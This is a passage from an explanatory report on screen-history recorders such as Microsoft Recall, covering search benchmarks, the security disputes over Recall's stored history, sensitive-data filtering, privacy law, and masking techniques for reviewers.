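| BM25 on OCR text | 58.6 | 56.7 | 35.3 | 0.34 |
| Best text index (embeddings merged with BM25) | 78.6 | 78.7 | 53.2 | 0.62 |
| Image embeddings, small model (SigLIP2-B) | 66.2 | 67.5 | 36.1 | 0.13 |
| Image embeddings, Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 83.4 | 84.5 | 58.2 | 2.33 |
| Image embeddings, Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.2 | 83.1 | 61.9 | 5.15 |
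| StreamEmbed (Qwen3-VL-2B) | 82.1 | 83.3 | 57.6 | 0.66 |

The fairest comparison between text and images uses Qwen3-VL-2B, which can embed either. Without extra training, it scored 73.5, 71.2 and 47.4 on the OCR text of the three histories, and 81.4, 82.3 and 58.6 on the images. Since the model is the same, the difference of 8 to 11 points comes from the input. Merging the text embeddings with BM25 added only one or two points.

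Ko and colleagues show four questions on which the two approaches disagreed. One was "Which television did I add to my newly created wishlist?" The text index's top result had many of the right words but came from another task, in which the person added an LG television to a shopping cart at Costco. For all four questions, the image index ranked the right recording first, while the text index ranked it between 16th and 752nd. Ko and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

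Every method did much worse on the agent's history, probably because the agent's recordings are harder to tell apart. Many of them are parts of one larger task, with the same websites and subject matter. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,000 questions about the first worker's recordings, and the agent used a different operating system, but that can't be the main cause because accuracy fell just as much for BM25 and the models that weren't fine-tuned.

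The scores are also much lower for questions that need several recordings. On the agent's history, StreamEmbed scored 59.4 on questions about one recording and 39.0 on questions about several. A reviewer who wants every payment to a certain supplier also needs several recordings, but near-identical snapshots of one payment can fill a list of ten results. Showing only one result per recording would probably help.

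The choice between Apple's OCR and the open-source RapidOCR made a difference of at most 1.6 points. Ko and colleagues report this only for the embedding indexes, which can tolerate a few misread words. BM25 would probably be more sensitive to them.

Ko and colleagues merged BM25 only with text embeddings, although merging it with an image index is an obvious thing to try. *Pix2Evidence* (2026) combines image and text search to answer general-knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 77.6% correctly. When the researchers limited the transcribed text to 128 characters, this fell to 72.1%, so the text seems to add something that the images lack. Giving a second model 50 candidates to re-rank instead of five raised the score to 82.2%.

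### What it costs to index images

At 2.33 seconds per snapshot, processing the 5,760 snapshots from an eight-hour day would take the graphics processor 3 hours 44 minutes. Because most of a screen repeats, StreamEmbed cuts this to just over an hour.

It first divides the screen into small blocks and skips most blocks that look the same as a neighbouring one, such as those in the white margin of a page. It keeps a sparse grid of the repeated blocks because skipping all of them lowered the score on the agent's history by about two points. It then compares the screen with the previous snapshot and reuses the model's intermediate results from that snapshot for blocks that haven't changed. Both shortcuts shift the embedding slightly, so Ko and colleagues trained a small addition to the model that moves the embedding back towards that of the full image.

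On the first worker's history, skipping repeated blocks reduced the time from 1.65 to 1.00 seconds, and reusing earlier results reduced it to 0.66. The earlier drop from 2.33 to 1.65 seconds came from a faster way of doing the same calculation in the model's first layer, which would speed up an ordinary image index just as much. Measured against that faster version, StreamEmbed is 2.5 times as fast rather than 3.5 times, which is still a large speedup for a loss of 1.3 points.

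On the three histories, StreamEmbed took 0.63 to 0.84 seconds per snapshot, about as long as the best text index, which took 0.62 to 0.69. Without a graphics processor, StreamEmbed took 1.87 to 2.61 seconds, and processing the full image took more than five, which is too slow for a recorder that takes a snapshot every five seconds.

Embeddings also take up memory. Each has 2,048 numbers and takes 4 KB, so keeping a year of them in working memory would take 8.6 GB, over half of the 16 GB in a basic Recall PC. Ko and colleagues therefore keep only the first 512 numbers in memory and reduce each to a single bit, which takes 64 bytes per snapshot and 0.13 GB a year. A search uses these short codes to choose 1,000 candidates, then ranks those with the full embeddings on disk. Searching five years of snapshots takes about a tenth of a second, including the time to embed the question.

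This compression didn't change Recall@10 on the two histories they tested. But they measured accuracy only on these real histories, and used artificial copies with added noise to measure speed and memory at larger sizes. A shortlist of 1,000 is 1.6% of 63,500 snapshots but only 0.05% of a year's 2.1 million, so the right snapshot could more easily be left off when searching a full year. A longer shortlist would remedy this with little extra computation.

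### Finding a task and finding a value

BM25's low score of 35.3 on the agent's history is weak evidence of how well text search would find a known string. The questions are full natural-language sentences written from descriptions of tasks, so many of their words never appeared on the screen. The value on screen is often the answer, so it isn't in the question. For example, if the question is what return date the person set, the search has to find the flight without the date. A reviewer who already has the date and wants to know where it appeared would type the date itself. Her result would depend on whether OCR read it correctly and how the index stored it, and ScreenMemEval tests neither.

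The high scores of the image indexes don't show that they can read values either. Ko and colleagues also ran StreamEmbed on screenshots shrunk to 480 × 270 pixels. If the original screen is 1,920 pixels wide, a digit 12 pixels high shrinks to 3 pixels, too small for anyone to read. StreamEmbed still scored 75.3 on the first worker's history, almost 17 points more than BM25 with the full OCR text. Most of the questions seem to be answerable from only the general look of a page, its pictures and its larger headings.

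A second experiment also suggests that the test did not depend on small grey digits. Raising StreamEmbed's tolerance for pixel differences from 8 levels to 128 would make it ignore a good deal of pale text, yet the scores fell by only one or two points.

Recall@10 also counts any snapshot from the right recording as a hit, however far it is from the moment that showed the answer. The agent's recordings average 71 snapshots, or about six minutes. A randomly chosen snapshot in a recording of that length would be, on average, about 24 snapshots, or two minutes, from that moment. That's close enough for someone who wants to reopen a document, but a reviewer checking which account number the agent submitted would still have to look through the rest of the recording, which would get tedious over fifty payments.

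Ko and colleagues prepared a stricter test for the agent's history, in which only snapshots that show the evidence for a question, and their near-duplicates, would count. They had GPT-6 Astra mark the snapshots that show the evidence. The first version of the paper describes this scoring in its appendix but gives no results from it. Those results would be the paper's most useful figures for anyone who wants to jump to a particular moment.

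### How often search finds the right part of a page

PixelRAG gives some idea of how much a stricter score might differ. Wang and colleagues took a Wikipedia corpus the size of the English edition, turned all seven million articles into images, cut the images into 30 million tiles and searched the tiles by image embedding. For comparison, they extracted the text from the pages' code and searched it with the same embedding model. A small vision-language model then answered each question from the top three results.

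On SimpleQA, image search found the right article 83.8% of the time and text search 77.4%. The final answers were correct for 78.8% and 71.6% of the questions. The text came straight from the pages, so OCR errors played no part in the difference. Wang and colleagues then checked how often the top three results included the particular part of the page that held the answer:

| Where the answer was | Image search | Text search |
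|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 63.9% | 44.1% |
| Infobox (the summary panel beside an article) | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| List | 36.9% | 28.6% |
| Table | 34.8% | 23.8% |

These figures are far below the 83.8% for finding the article. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because many answers appear in more than one place, so a search that missed the table may have found the same fact in a paragraph. Even so, both methods did worst on tables, where many amounts appear.

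In 55% of the cases where text search failed, the right passage ranked too low. Infoboxes contain so many keywords matching almost any question about the article that they ranked above the useful paragraph. In another 37%, the text extraction software had lost the answer, often by flattening a table. OCR on a screenshot wouldn't lose a table that way, though it might scramble the order of the cells.

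PixelRAG and StreamEmbed both report that image search does better, but they aren't independent evidence. Yichuan Wang, Joseph Gonzalez and Sewon Min co-wrote both papers, which rely on the same family of embedding models. Web articles are also tidier than a desktop with several windows open.

### An earlier test that favoured text

Wang and Chen (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *MIRIX*. Their system has a language model read the screenshots and write notes about them, sorts the notes into six kinds of memory, and then discards the images. One kind holds details that must stay exact, such as addresses and phone numbers. To test the system, they built ScreenshotVQA from the screenshots of three PhD students, who recorded their computers for between a day and about six weeks. The students wrote 87 questions about their own histories.

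MIRIX answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1. A system that used image embeddings to pick 50 screenshots and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer from those got 44.1%. Gemini got 11.7% when given the latest 3,600 screenshots at once, each shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels. MIRIX's notes took up 16 MB on average, compared with 15 GB for the original images.

The image search in this comparison was weak by current standards. It used an older model, SigLIP, that shrinks each image to 384 × 384 pixels, while the students' screens were 2K to 4K. ScreenMemEval's results suggest a newer model would have done considerably better. The test also scores Gemini's answers, so a wrong answer could mean that the search failed or that Gemini misread the right screenshot.

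The numbers are also unreliable. The overall score is an average over the three students, one of whom supplied only 11 questions, so a single answer to one of those questions moves the score by about three points. For the student with 21 questions, the paper gives MIRIX 56.67%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 21 can produce. MIRIX probably beat this image search, since it led for all three students, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

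The bigger drawback for a reviewer is that MIRIX keeps no images, so she can't check its notes against what was on screen, just as she can't check Chronicle's summaries.

### Tests of Recall's search

There appears to be no published measurement of how often Recall's search finds the right snapshot. Reviewers have described individual searches, most of which went well. Windows Central's *The verdict is in* describes finding a smartwatch by typing "watch"; the writer had noticed it in an advert but never clicked on it. Android Authority's reviewer searched for a breed of dog and at first overlooked the dog in the resulting snapshot because it was so small. During the same trial, Recall stopped working properly for a while, though it still opened, and a search would have found nothing from that period.

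Both examples concern pictures. A reviewer on techyes.pages.dev (2024) searched for an exact value, "£85", which was the best price they remembered for a product, and the search brought up the price immediately. The reviewer knew how the price looked on the page and could tell at a glance that the result was right. None of these reviewers reports searching for a list of values known to have been on screen and counting how many Recall missed.

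## The dispute over how Microsoft Recall secures its history

Recall's index lets a user find a price they saw on screen in seconds, and anyone who copied the index could search it just as fast. In the first version, other software on the PC could read the text. Microsoft postponed the launch, rebuilt the storage and released Recall in April 2025. The new version protects the stored files much better, and the dispute since then has mostly been about what happens to the text and images after the user signs in to view them.

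### The first version

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to launch it on 18 June with the first Copilot+ PCs. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the PC would encrypt the snapshots and analyse them without sending them to Microsoft or anyone else. Brinkmann (2024) noted in *TotalRecall* that Recall was on by default.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Recall running before its launch and reported his findings in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Recall extracted the text from each screenshot and wrote it, unencrypted, to a SQLite database in the user's folder. Reading the database didn't require administrator rights. Beaumont also said he could show another account on the same PC opening the database, although Microsoft had said only the user could.

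Microsoft said that the PC encrypted the data, and disk encryption does stop a thief who takes a switched-off laptop from reading its files. But once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs she runs, including malware. According to Security Affairs, Microsoft had told news outlets that a hacker couldn't steal Recall data remotely. Beaumont tried to steal the data from his own PC with an ordinary infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords and sends them to criminals. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data.

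Some people replied that an attacker who gets malware onto a PC can already steal the user's data, with or without Recall. That is partly true, since malware can read the user's documents and watch the screen. But it can watch only what appears after it arrives, while a screen history also gives it the previous months. Beaumont pointed out that this includes emails and chat messages that the user has since deleted, because Recall kept its own copy of the text.

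In early June Alexander Hagenah, an executive director at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, released TotalRecall, a free tool that could search the whole Recall database. According to the tool's description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a user can search for a word within a range of dates, and the example looks for "password" over two days. The description calls the code "very basic". It did not need to be complex because Recall had already done the difficult part by turning the images into text.

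### What a text index adds for a thief

Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, pointed out that malware could now target a single file full of valuable information. Beaumont found that several days of work took up only about 90 KB in that file. If that covers a five-day week, three months come to about 1.2 MB, which takes one second to upload at 10 megabits per second.

The images are far larger than the text. Recall is now allotted 25 GB by default on a 256 GB drive, and sending that much at the same speed would take about five and a half hours. Beaumont's figure seems low for someone who reads on screen all day, but even a hundred times as much text would take only a minute and a half to send.

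The difference matters because security software needs time to react. In ten minutes, malware on this connection could send all the text but only 3% of the images.

A thief who got only the images would still have to run OCR on them to search their text. At 100 KB each, 25 GB holds 250,000 snapshots. At the 0.34 seconds per snapshot that Ko and colleagues measured, OCR would take a laptop about a day. Someone spying on one executive would be willing to wait that long. A gang with images from a thousand victims would need almost three years on the same laptop, or would have to pay for many computers. If the gang had stolen the text too, it could search all thousand histories for a bank's name right away.

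A text index makes a stolen screen history much quicker to exploit, especially for criminals who steal from many people at once, though a history containing only images wouldn't be safe either. Thieves can also use the index to find the few images worth taking. Features that help a reviewer can make this worse. For example, a separate field for account numbers would spare her many failed searches, but it would also give a thief a list of those numbers.

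Beaumont expected thieves to target companies' customers in the same way. An insurance company employee sees customer records all day, so anyone who stole her Recall database could reconstruct those records without breaking into the insurer's systems. The insurer might never find out where the leak came from.

### Postponement and release

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft announced changes to the version due eleven days later. Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before they could search or open the timeline. Windows would decrypt snapshots only after this sign-in, and Microsoft had also encrypted the search index.

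On 13 June Microsoft postponed the general launch and said it would first offer Recall to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test early versions of Windows. It said it wanted their feedback and mentioned neither researcher, but iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* and a timeline by Voss link the delay to Hagenah's tool. The timing makes some connection likely.

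Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* disputes the 2024 criticism, objecting that Hagenah took Recall from pre-release versions of Windows and removed its security protections. The public never received the first version, and Beaumont ran it on a PC without the neural processing unit that Recall requires, but the launch was less than three weeks away. Microsoft also didn't announce encryption of the search index until after the criticism, which suggests that the readable database was part of the design, not a result of how the researchers had installed it.

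Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a more thorough redesign on 27 September. Insiders were due to get it in October, according to CRN's *Microsoft AI PC Recall Feature Gets Security Update*. Voss reports that they got it in November and that the general release on Copilot+ PCs followed in April 2025, although Microsoft kept the preview label.

### How the redesigned version protects the history

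Suppose a user searches her history for the supplier Hartwell. Recall asks her to sign in with her face or fingerprint, which lets it use encryption keys that work only for her and only on that PC. It decrypts the index and runs the search inside a protected area of memory. It then releases the matching snapshots to a background service, which passes them to the window that displays them. After a while the authorisation expires and she has to sign in again.

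Requiring users to opt in mainly reduces the number of victims, because malware that infects a thousand PCs will find a history only on those whose owners turned Recall on. It also makes people more likely to know the history exists, but it doesn't protect the history of anyone who turns Recall on.

Windows Hello stops a colleague at an unlocked PC from opening the Recall history. It should also stop malware that looks for the history while the user is doing something else. gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024), which summarises another writer's test of the preview, says the sign-in should keep out most malware.

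The sign-in gives less protection against people the user lives with. Microsoft requires a face or fingerprint to set up Recall but afterwards accepts a PIN as a fallback, so that a broken sensor doesn't lock users out of their history. A partner who knows the PIN could probably open that history. Beaumont reported in 2024 that privacy specialists were extremely worried about domestic abuse, and the redesign only partly addresses that concern.

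Remote access is another gap. Chipp.in reports that Recall doesn't block remote desktop software, though Recall still asks for the sign-in. A fraudster who has persuaded someone to hand over control of a PC "to fix a problem" might well persuade them to sign in to Recall too.

The encryption keys depend on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the PC. If someone copies Recall's files to another computer, or takes the drive out of a stolen laptop, the data stays unreadable without the chip. Microsoft also ties the keys to one user's Windows Hello identity, which should prevent another account from reading the history in the way Beaumont described. The chip does not protect against malware that is already running when the owner signs in, because Recall has to use the keys then to display the history.

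The protected area of memory is a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates this memory so that neither administrators nor the core of Windows can read it. The enclave protects against much more powerful malware than the infostealer Beaumont used. Even a program with full control of Windows shouldn't be able to copy the keys or read the decrypted index. Microsoft encrypts the embeddings as well as the snapshots because embeddings may also reveal private information.

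But the enclave can't protect snapshots once they leave it, and they have to leave it to be displayed. The background service that receives the results runs as a protected process, using the same technology that shields antivirus software from attack. Microsoft labels the window that displays the results "untrusted", a security term meaning that the rest of the system shouldn't rely on it being safe. That window is outside the enclave, but it still has to receive decrypted text and images.

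Microsoft tried to reduce this risk by limiting how long the sign-in lasts and how many requests a program can make. It wrote that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when the user signs in. The September post gave no figure for either limit, so outsiders couldn't tell how much a malicious program might collect in one session. An internal team had tested Recall for months and an outside company had reviewed it, but the post didn't include their findings.

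### The 2026 finding and Microsoft's reply

Hagenah reported a weakness in the new design to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. After the user signs in, Recall passes decrypted content to an ordinary process for display. Other software running as that user can reach it there without administrator rights and without breaking the encryption.

Hagenah demonstrated this with a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) quotes him as saying the tool can extract everything Recall has ever captured. If so, the limits on time and requests did little to reduce the damage. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes his comparison: "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall." He praised the encryption and the enclave, but located the problem entirely in what happens afterwards.

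Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, four weeks after Hagenah's report, and told him that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". David Weston, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Security, said that the tool neither bypassed a security boundary nor gained unauthorised access to data. He also pointed to the limits on time and requests.

The way Windows treats programs helps explain this reply. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Windows intentionally lets processes interact, which antivirus software depends on. A program normally gets the permissions of the user who starts it, even if she doesn't know what it does. By that standard, software that reads her history after she has unlocked it hasn't crossed a security boundary.

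Thurrott agrees with Microsoft, arguing that Recall protects data just as the company has always claimed and that Hagenah has shown only that people can run malicious programs after signing in to Windows. Thurrott adds that Recall sends none of this data to Microsoft and that anyone who is worried can leave it off. Both points are correct, but neither helps someone who turns Recall on and later installs malware by mistake.

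The two sides agree on most of the facts. Weston's statement doesn't deny that the tool works, and Microsoft said in a 2024 post that the display window was outside the enclave, so it can fairly say that it documented the design. But in the same post, Microsoft presented the sign-in as a defence against malware that rides along with the user, as Hagenah's tool does. Whether or not this counts as a vulnerability, a user who read the post would probably have expected more protection than they got.

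The redesign is still a considerable improvement. In 2024 malware could take the text at any time, even if the user had never opened Recall, whereas the 2026 method works only after the user signs in. Hagenah told CSO Online that the opt-in and the hardware requirement limit how many people are exposed, but he considers the method realistic for spying on selected targets.

A fix seems feasible, although PC Gamer thinks a complete one would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. Hagenah proposes more modest changes. In the short term, Microsoft could protect the program that displays the timeline, which would block his particular method. A lasting solution would keep the decrypted content inside a protected area while Windows draws it on the screen. Microsoft already protects the background service that handles the same content, so at least the short-term fix should be possible.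 As of April 2026, Tech Brew saw no sign that a fix was coming.

Hagenah published the tool's code so that security companies could learn to detect such attacks before criminals developed their own. Detection seems to need improvement. Beaumont wrote that in a separate test in March, an ordinary program could read Recall's database and his security software raised no alert. His post was only a few lines long, so it is weaker evidence than Hagenah's full report.

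iTnews mentions two further findings that may be more serious. Hagenah said he could extract screenshots and read some metadata without any Windows Hello sign-in. Microsoft's defence depends on the user having authorised access, and here she wouldn't have done so. But iTnews doesn't report how many screenshots he could get this way or how Microsoft responded, so it's hard to know how much this weakens the design.

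He also found that an ordinary user account could delete Recall data without signing in. This matters more for using the history as evidence than for privacy. If software on a PC can erase snapshots without the owner's approval, a gap in the timeline might mean that nothing happened, that Recall was paused, or that a program removed the record. A reviewer would need a copy stored where the software under review can't change it.

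### Reports of another redesign

In January 2026 Huculak reported that Microsoft was rethinking Recall, which sources said had failed to deliver the intended experience. Microsoft was reportedly looking for ways to develop the idea further, perhaps under another name.

The test app Project Pantheon may be one result of the dispute, though Microsoft hasn't confirmed a connection and there is no evidence that Pantheon will replace Recall. Pantheon saves only what the user selects, so it would leave less to steal than Recall does. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* adds that people have to install Pantheon from the Microsoft Store, so most PCs wouldn't have it.

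Huculak reports that Microsoft has considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate access controls for each application. Per-application controls could address Hagenah's objection more directly than a sign-in does, because permission would depend on the program as well as the user. They would work only if malware couldn't take over a program that already had permission.

However, the version of Pantheon in testing can use AI models in the cloud, unlike Recall. It also includes a server that could let other companies' AI tools, such as Claude and Cursor, read the saved material. The material could then leak from any connected tool, even if Pantheon itself stored it securely.

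The most recent report, the German article *Windows 11* (2026), said in November 2026 that Microsoft apparently plans to roll Recall out more widely after some changes. If more people start using it, the weakness Hagenah found will matter more unless those changes also protect the content while it is displayed.

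## Keeping sensitive material and other people's data out of the index

Encryption doesn't protect a snapshot while its owner is looking at it, so it also matters what a recorder stores. Recorders can limit this by excluding chosen apps and websites, skipping private browser windows, filtering out sensitive content, and deleting snapshots after a set time. Recall does all four. Its sensitive-content filter missed quite a lot in tests, and when it works, it can remove screens a reviewer needs to check a payment.

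### Exclusions, private windows and deletion

Recall users can list apps and websites to keep out of their history. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, adding a bank's address also filters its subdomains and all the pages under it. Users who forget to list a site can later delete the snapshots that contain it all at once.

The website filter works in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera, and only for the tab in front. A site's name can still appear in a snapshot, in a background tab's title or in the browser history. If the site belongs to a clinic or a divorce lawyer, its name alone may be sensitive. Snapshots can also capture posts from an excluded social network when they appear inside a news article.

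Recall skips private windows even if the user hasn't listed any sites, both in the same four browsers and in others built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. But she has to remember to open a private window beforehand, just as she has to remember to list a site.

Deleting snapshots also removes material that nobody thought to exclude. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* says users can limit how long snapshots are kept, with the same options that companies have, from 30 to 180 days or no limit. In test versions of Windows in 2025, Microsoft changed the default on new PCs from no limit to 90 days. Users can also delete snapshots from the past hour, day, week or month.

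A shorter retention limit leaves less for a thief to take, but it also gives reviewers less time to check what happened. If an agent pays the wrong account on 2 March and someone notices in mid-April while checking the March bank statement, a history with a 30-day limit will no longer contain the payment.

### What Recall's detector looks for

Recall's sensitive information filter is on by default and checks snapshots on the PC. It uses the same classification software as Purview, Microsoft's product for protecting companies' confidential data. Microsoft lists more than 100 types of information that the filter detects, including credit card numbers, IBANs, US bank account numbers, passwords, access keys for Microsoft's cloud services, and the tax, identity and driving licence numbers of dozens of countries.

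The list consists almost entirely of identifiers and passwords. It leaves out amounts, names, email addresses, private messages and medical notes. It also leaves out some identifiers. It includes the British health service number but not the sort codes and eight-digit account numbers that British banks use for domestic payments, and the only passport numbers it includes are Philippine ones.

When the filter detects something on the list, Recall doesn't save the snapshot, so everything else on the screen is lost too, including the amount beside the account number and any unrelated email in the next window. Companies can add a more precise filter to the PCs they manage by connecting data loss prevention software, which removes the window with the sensitive data and keeps the rest of the snapshot. For now, Microsoft supports only Purview for this.

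A filter can recognise some identifiers much more easily than others. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, so only one in ten random 16-digit numbers could be valid. A US Social Security number is nine digits with no check digit, and dropping every screen with a nine-digit number would lose many order pages, so the filter has to rely on nearby words such as "SSN". Passwords are harder to recognise because they have no fixed format.

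### Tests of the filter

The journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter twice. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* describes his first test, in December 2024. The Register published the results of his second test on 1 August 2025, according to BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* and PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* summarise the second test.

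| Test | On screen | What Recall did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Card number and login in Notepad, next to "Capital One Visa" | Saved it |
| 2024 | Social Security number, name and birth date in a PDF loan application | Saved it |
| 2024 | Card details in a web form that Piltch had made | Saved it |
| 2024 | Card details on the payment pages of two online shops | Left them out |
| 2025 | Bank's home page, balance and deposits | Saved them |
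| 2025 | Bank account and routing numbers | Left them out |
| 2025 | Social Security number in Word, labelled "My SS#" | Left it out |
| 2025 | The same, labelled "Soc. #" | Saved it |
| 2025 | Usernames and passwords in a document, without labels | Saved them |

Most of the numbers in the 2024 test were made up. An invented card number usually has the wrong check digit, so a good filter might rightly ignore it. But Piltch also tried one of his own cards and got the same results.

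The filter seems to have improved between the tests. Tom's Guide reports that in 2025 it caught most Social Security numbers and some passwords. According to PC Gamer, it usually worked when words such as "password" or "pay" were on screen. In 2024, a form that explicitly asked for a credit card number didn't trigger the filter.

These results don't give a failure rate, because Piltch chose cases likely to cause trouble. The cases were ordinary, though, and plenty of people keep passwords in an unlabelled document. Microsoft replied to the 2024 test by pointing to a blog post in which it promised to keep improving the filter and asked users to report what it missed. Its help pages say in one place that Recall won't save snapshots with sensitive information, but *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* claims only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such information, which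 fits the tests better.

Piltch was looking for sensitive screens that Recall saved. Mistakenly dropping a harmless screen is harder to notice because it leaves nothing to look at, and it may be the more serious error for someone who uses the history as evidence.

### People who never agreed to be recorded

When someone reads a friend's disappearing message on a PC with Recall turned on, Recall saves a copy that remains after the messaging app deletes the original, as AdGuard's *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks* points out. The sender didn't agree to this and probably won't find out.

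Recall saves messages that the friend would never have thought to keep, and makes them searchable. The friend could always have taken a screenshot, but would have had to decide to do so for each message.

Microsoft says that Recall doesn't use facial recognition, but that a search may still identify someone in a picture from the rest of the image, such as a famous athlete from the team shirt and number. A colleague in a group photo might also turn up in a search because of a name badge.

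Microsoft responds to privacy complaints about Recall by saying that the user controls it. She has to opt in, the snapshots stay on her PC, and an icon shows when Recall is saving them. She can also pause it, delete snapshots or remove it from Windows. This is a good answer for the user, but it gives the people who write to her no control.

The case for Recall is that it helps people find things they would otherwise lose. Fortune (2024) reported the privacy concerns but thought Recall could clearly be useful to many people. In *A total Recall for data protection*, the law firm Shoosmiths describes the benefit as making life "very slightly easier for the forgetful user", which it considers a poor reason to store large amounts of other people's data without their knowledge. That description seems too dismissive, because people spend a good deal of their working day going back to things they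 have seen, and the help could be considerable for someone with a poor memory. Even so, the people who appear on the user's screen bear part of the risk and get none of the benefit.

### How Signal, Brave and AdGuard block Recall

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, began hiding its window from Recall in May 2025. Windows lets an app mark a window so that it appears blank in screenshots, a feature that video services use to prevent copying. Signal now sets this mark by default on Windows 11.

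The mark blocks every kind of screenshot, not only Recall's. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) acknowledges that some screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight may stop working properly. Users can turn the protection off after a warning. Signal accepted this drawback because Microsoft had given app developers no way to block Recall alone. An agent that works from screenshots presumably couldn't read Signal either, and a recorder that reviewers relied on would store a blank rectangle in place of its window.

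Signal's protection also works only on the device where it is switched on. Signal's *Screen Security* notes that it doesn't stop another person from taking a screenshot on their own device. If the friend in the earlier example has turned the setting off, Recall can save the message regardless of the sender's setting.

The Brave browser uses a method with fewer side effects. Since version 1.81, it has reported every tab to Windows as private, so Recall skips them all, but ordinary screenshots and screen readers still work. Users who want Recall can allow it in Brave's settings. Only browsers can use this method. In *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, Sahib credits Microsoft with improving Recall but argues that a browsing history shouldn't end up in a permanent database by accident. He is especially concerned about people with abusive partners.

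AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, went further and added a setting that disables Recall on the whole PC. The setting turns on automatically when the user enables AdGuard's tracking protection. AdGuard argues that PINs are easy to crack and that filters may miss sensitive content. The tests support the point about filters, but AdGuard sells privacy software and so has a commercial interest in people having these concerns.

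### What regulators have done

Regulators contacted Microsoft within two days of its announcement of Recall in May 2024. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024) said it was asking Microsoft what safeguards protected users' privacy. It also said that companies should use personal data only as far as a specific purpose requires, and should assess the risks before releasing a product. Microsoft described Recall as an "optional experience", according to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, told Fortune that it had also contacted the company.

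Neither regulator appears to have published a finding on Recall since. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three inquiries that the regulator announced that year, into children's health records at an Irish hospital, TikTok's transfers of data to China, and the use of data from X to train AI. Recall isn't among them, though regulators also question companies without opening a formal inquiry. Microsoft now offers Recall in the European Economic Area, but companies don't generally need a regulator's approval to release software, so this shows only that nobody has stopped it.

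The law may not help the sender of the disappearing message much. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law in the EU and, in a separate version, the UK, exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who uses Recall at home to look up old chats is probably exempt. Shoosmiths says the GDPR covers only work use, which is slightly too narrow, because it might also cover the treasurer of a local club.

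A business has no such exemption. If its staff use Recall while handling customer records, it needs a lawful reason to keep those screens and has to explain why the copies are necessary. Customers can ask for the data it holds about them, and Shoosmiths warns that a company can't simply delete the data once such a request arrives. Recall makes these requests harder to answer because administrators can't open employees' snapshots and Recall deletes the oldest ones automatically. A company that records its agents' screens would have the same duties, but it could search the recordings itself.

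### How filtering removes evidence

Suppose an agent pays a supplier, Hartwell, 4,800 through a bank's website while a recorder with a filter like Recall's is running. The payment form shows Hartwell's IBAN next to the amount. If the filter recognises the IBAN, the recorder drops every snapshot of the completed form.

Piltch saw this happen on the shopping sites, where Recall kept only a blank form or the screens before and after it. A shopper would want that, but a reviewer who searches for 4,800 might find the invoice and a confirmation page without the form on which the agent entered the account number. The recording would then not show any mistake the agent made on that form. When the filter fails, both the reviewer and anyone who steals the history can see the completed form.

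A recorder that drops snapshots should at least leave a note in the timeline, such as "14:32, browser, IBAN detected", so that the reviewer knows a screen is missing and roughly why.

### Masking the characters

Masking keeps the snapshot but covers the sensitive characters with a solid block and removes them from the extracted text. OCR software outputs the position of each piece of text, which the program uses to place the block. The reviewer can still see the amount, the recipient's name and the button the agent was about to click.

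Programs often leave the last four digits of a masked account number visible, as on a shop receipt. These digits help catch an unrelated account, which has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching Hartwell's last four. They are much less useful for catching typing errors, because if the agent swapped two digits near the start of the number, the masked form would still look correct.

The program also has to mask every copy of a number, which may also appear in the accessibility text, the window title or the action log. If it computes embeddings, it should do so after masking. If the detector accepts only IBANs with correct check digits and OCR misreads one digit, the detector will leave the number unmasked, and anyone who opens the image can read the true number.

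### Storing a hash of the value

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but even a small change to the text produces a completely different one. There is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. A recorder could therefore mask Hartwell's IBAN and store its hash. When the reviewer types the IBAN, the program removes the spaces, hashes the result and looks for that hash in the index. If there is a match, the reviewer knows the IBAN was on screen, even though the index doesn't contain the number itself.

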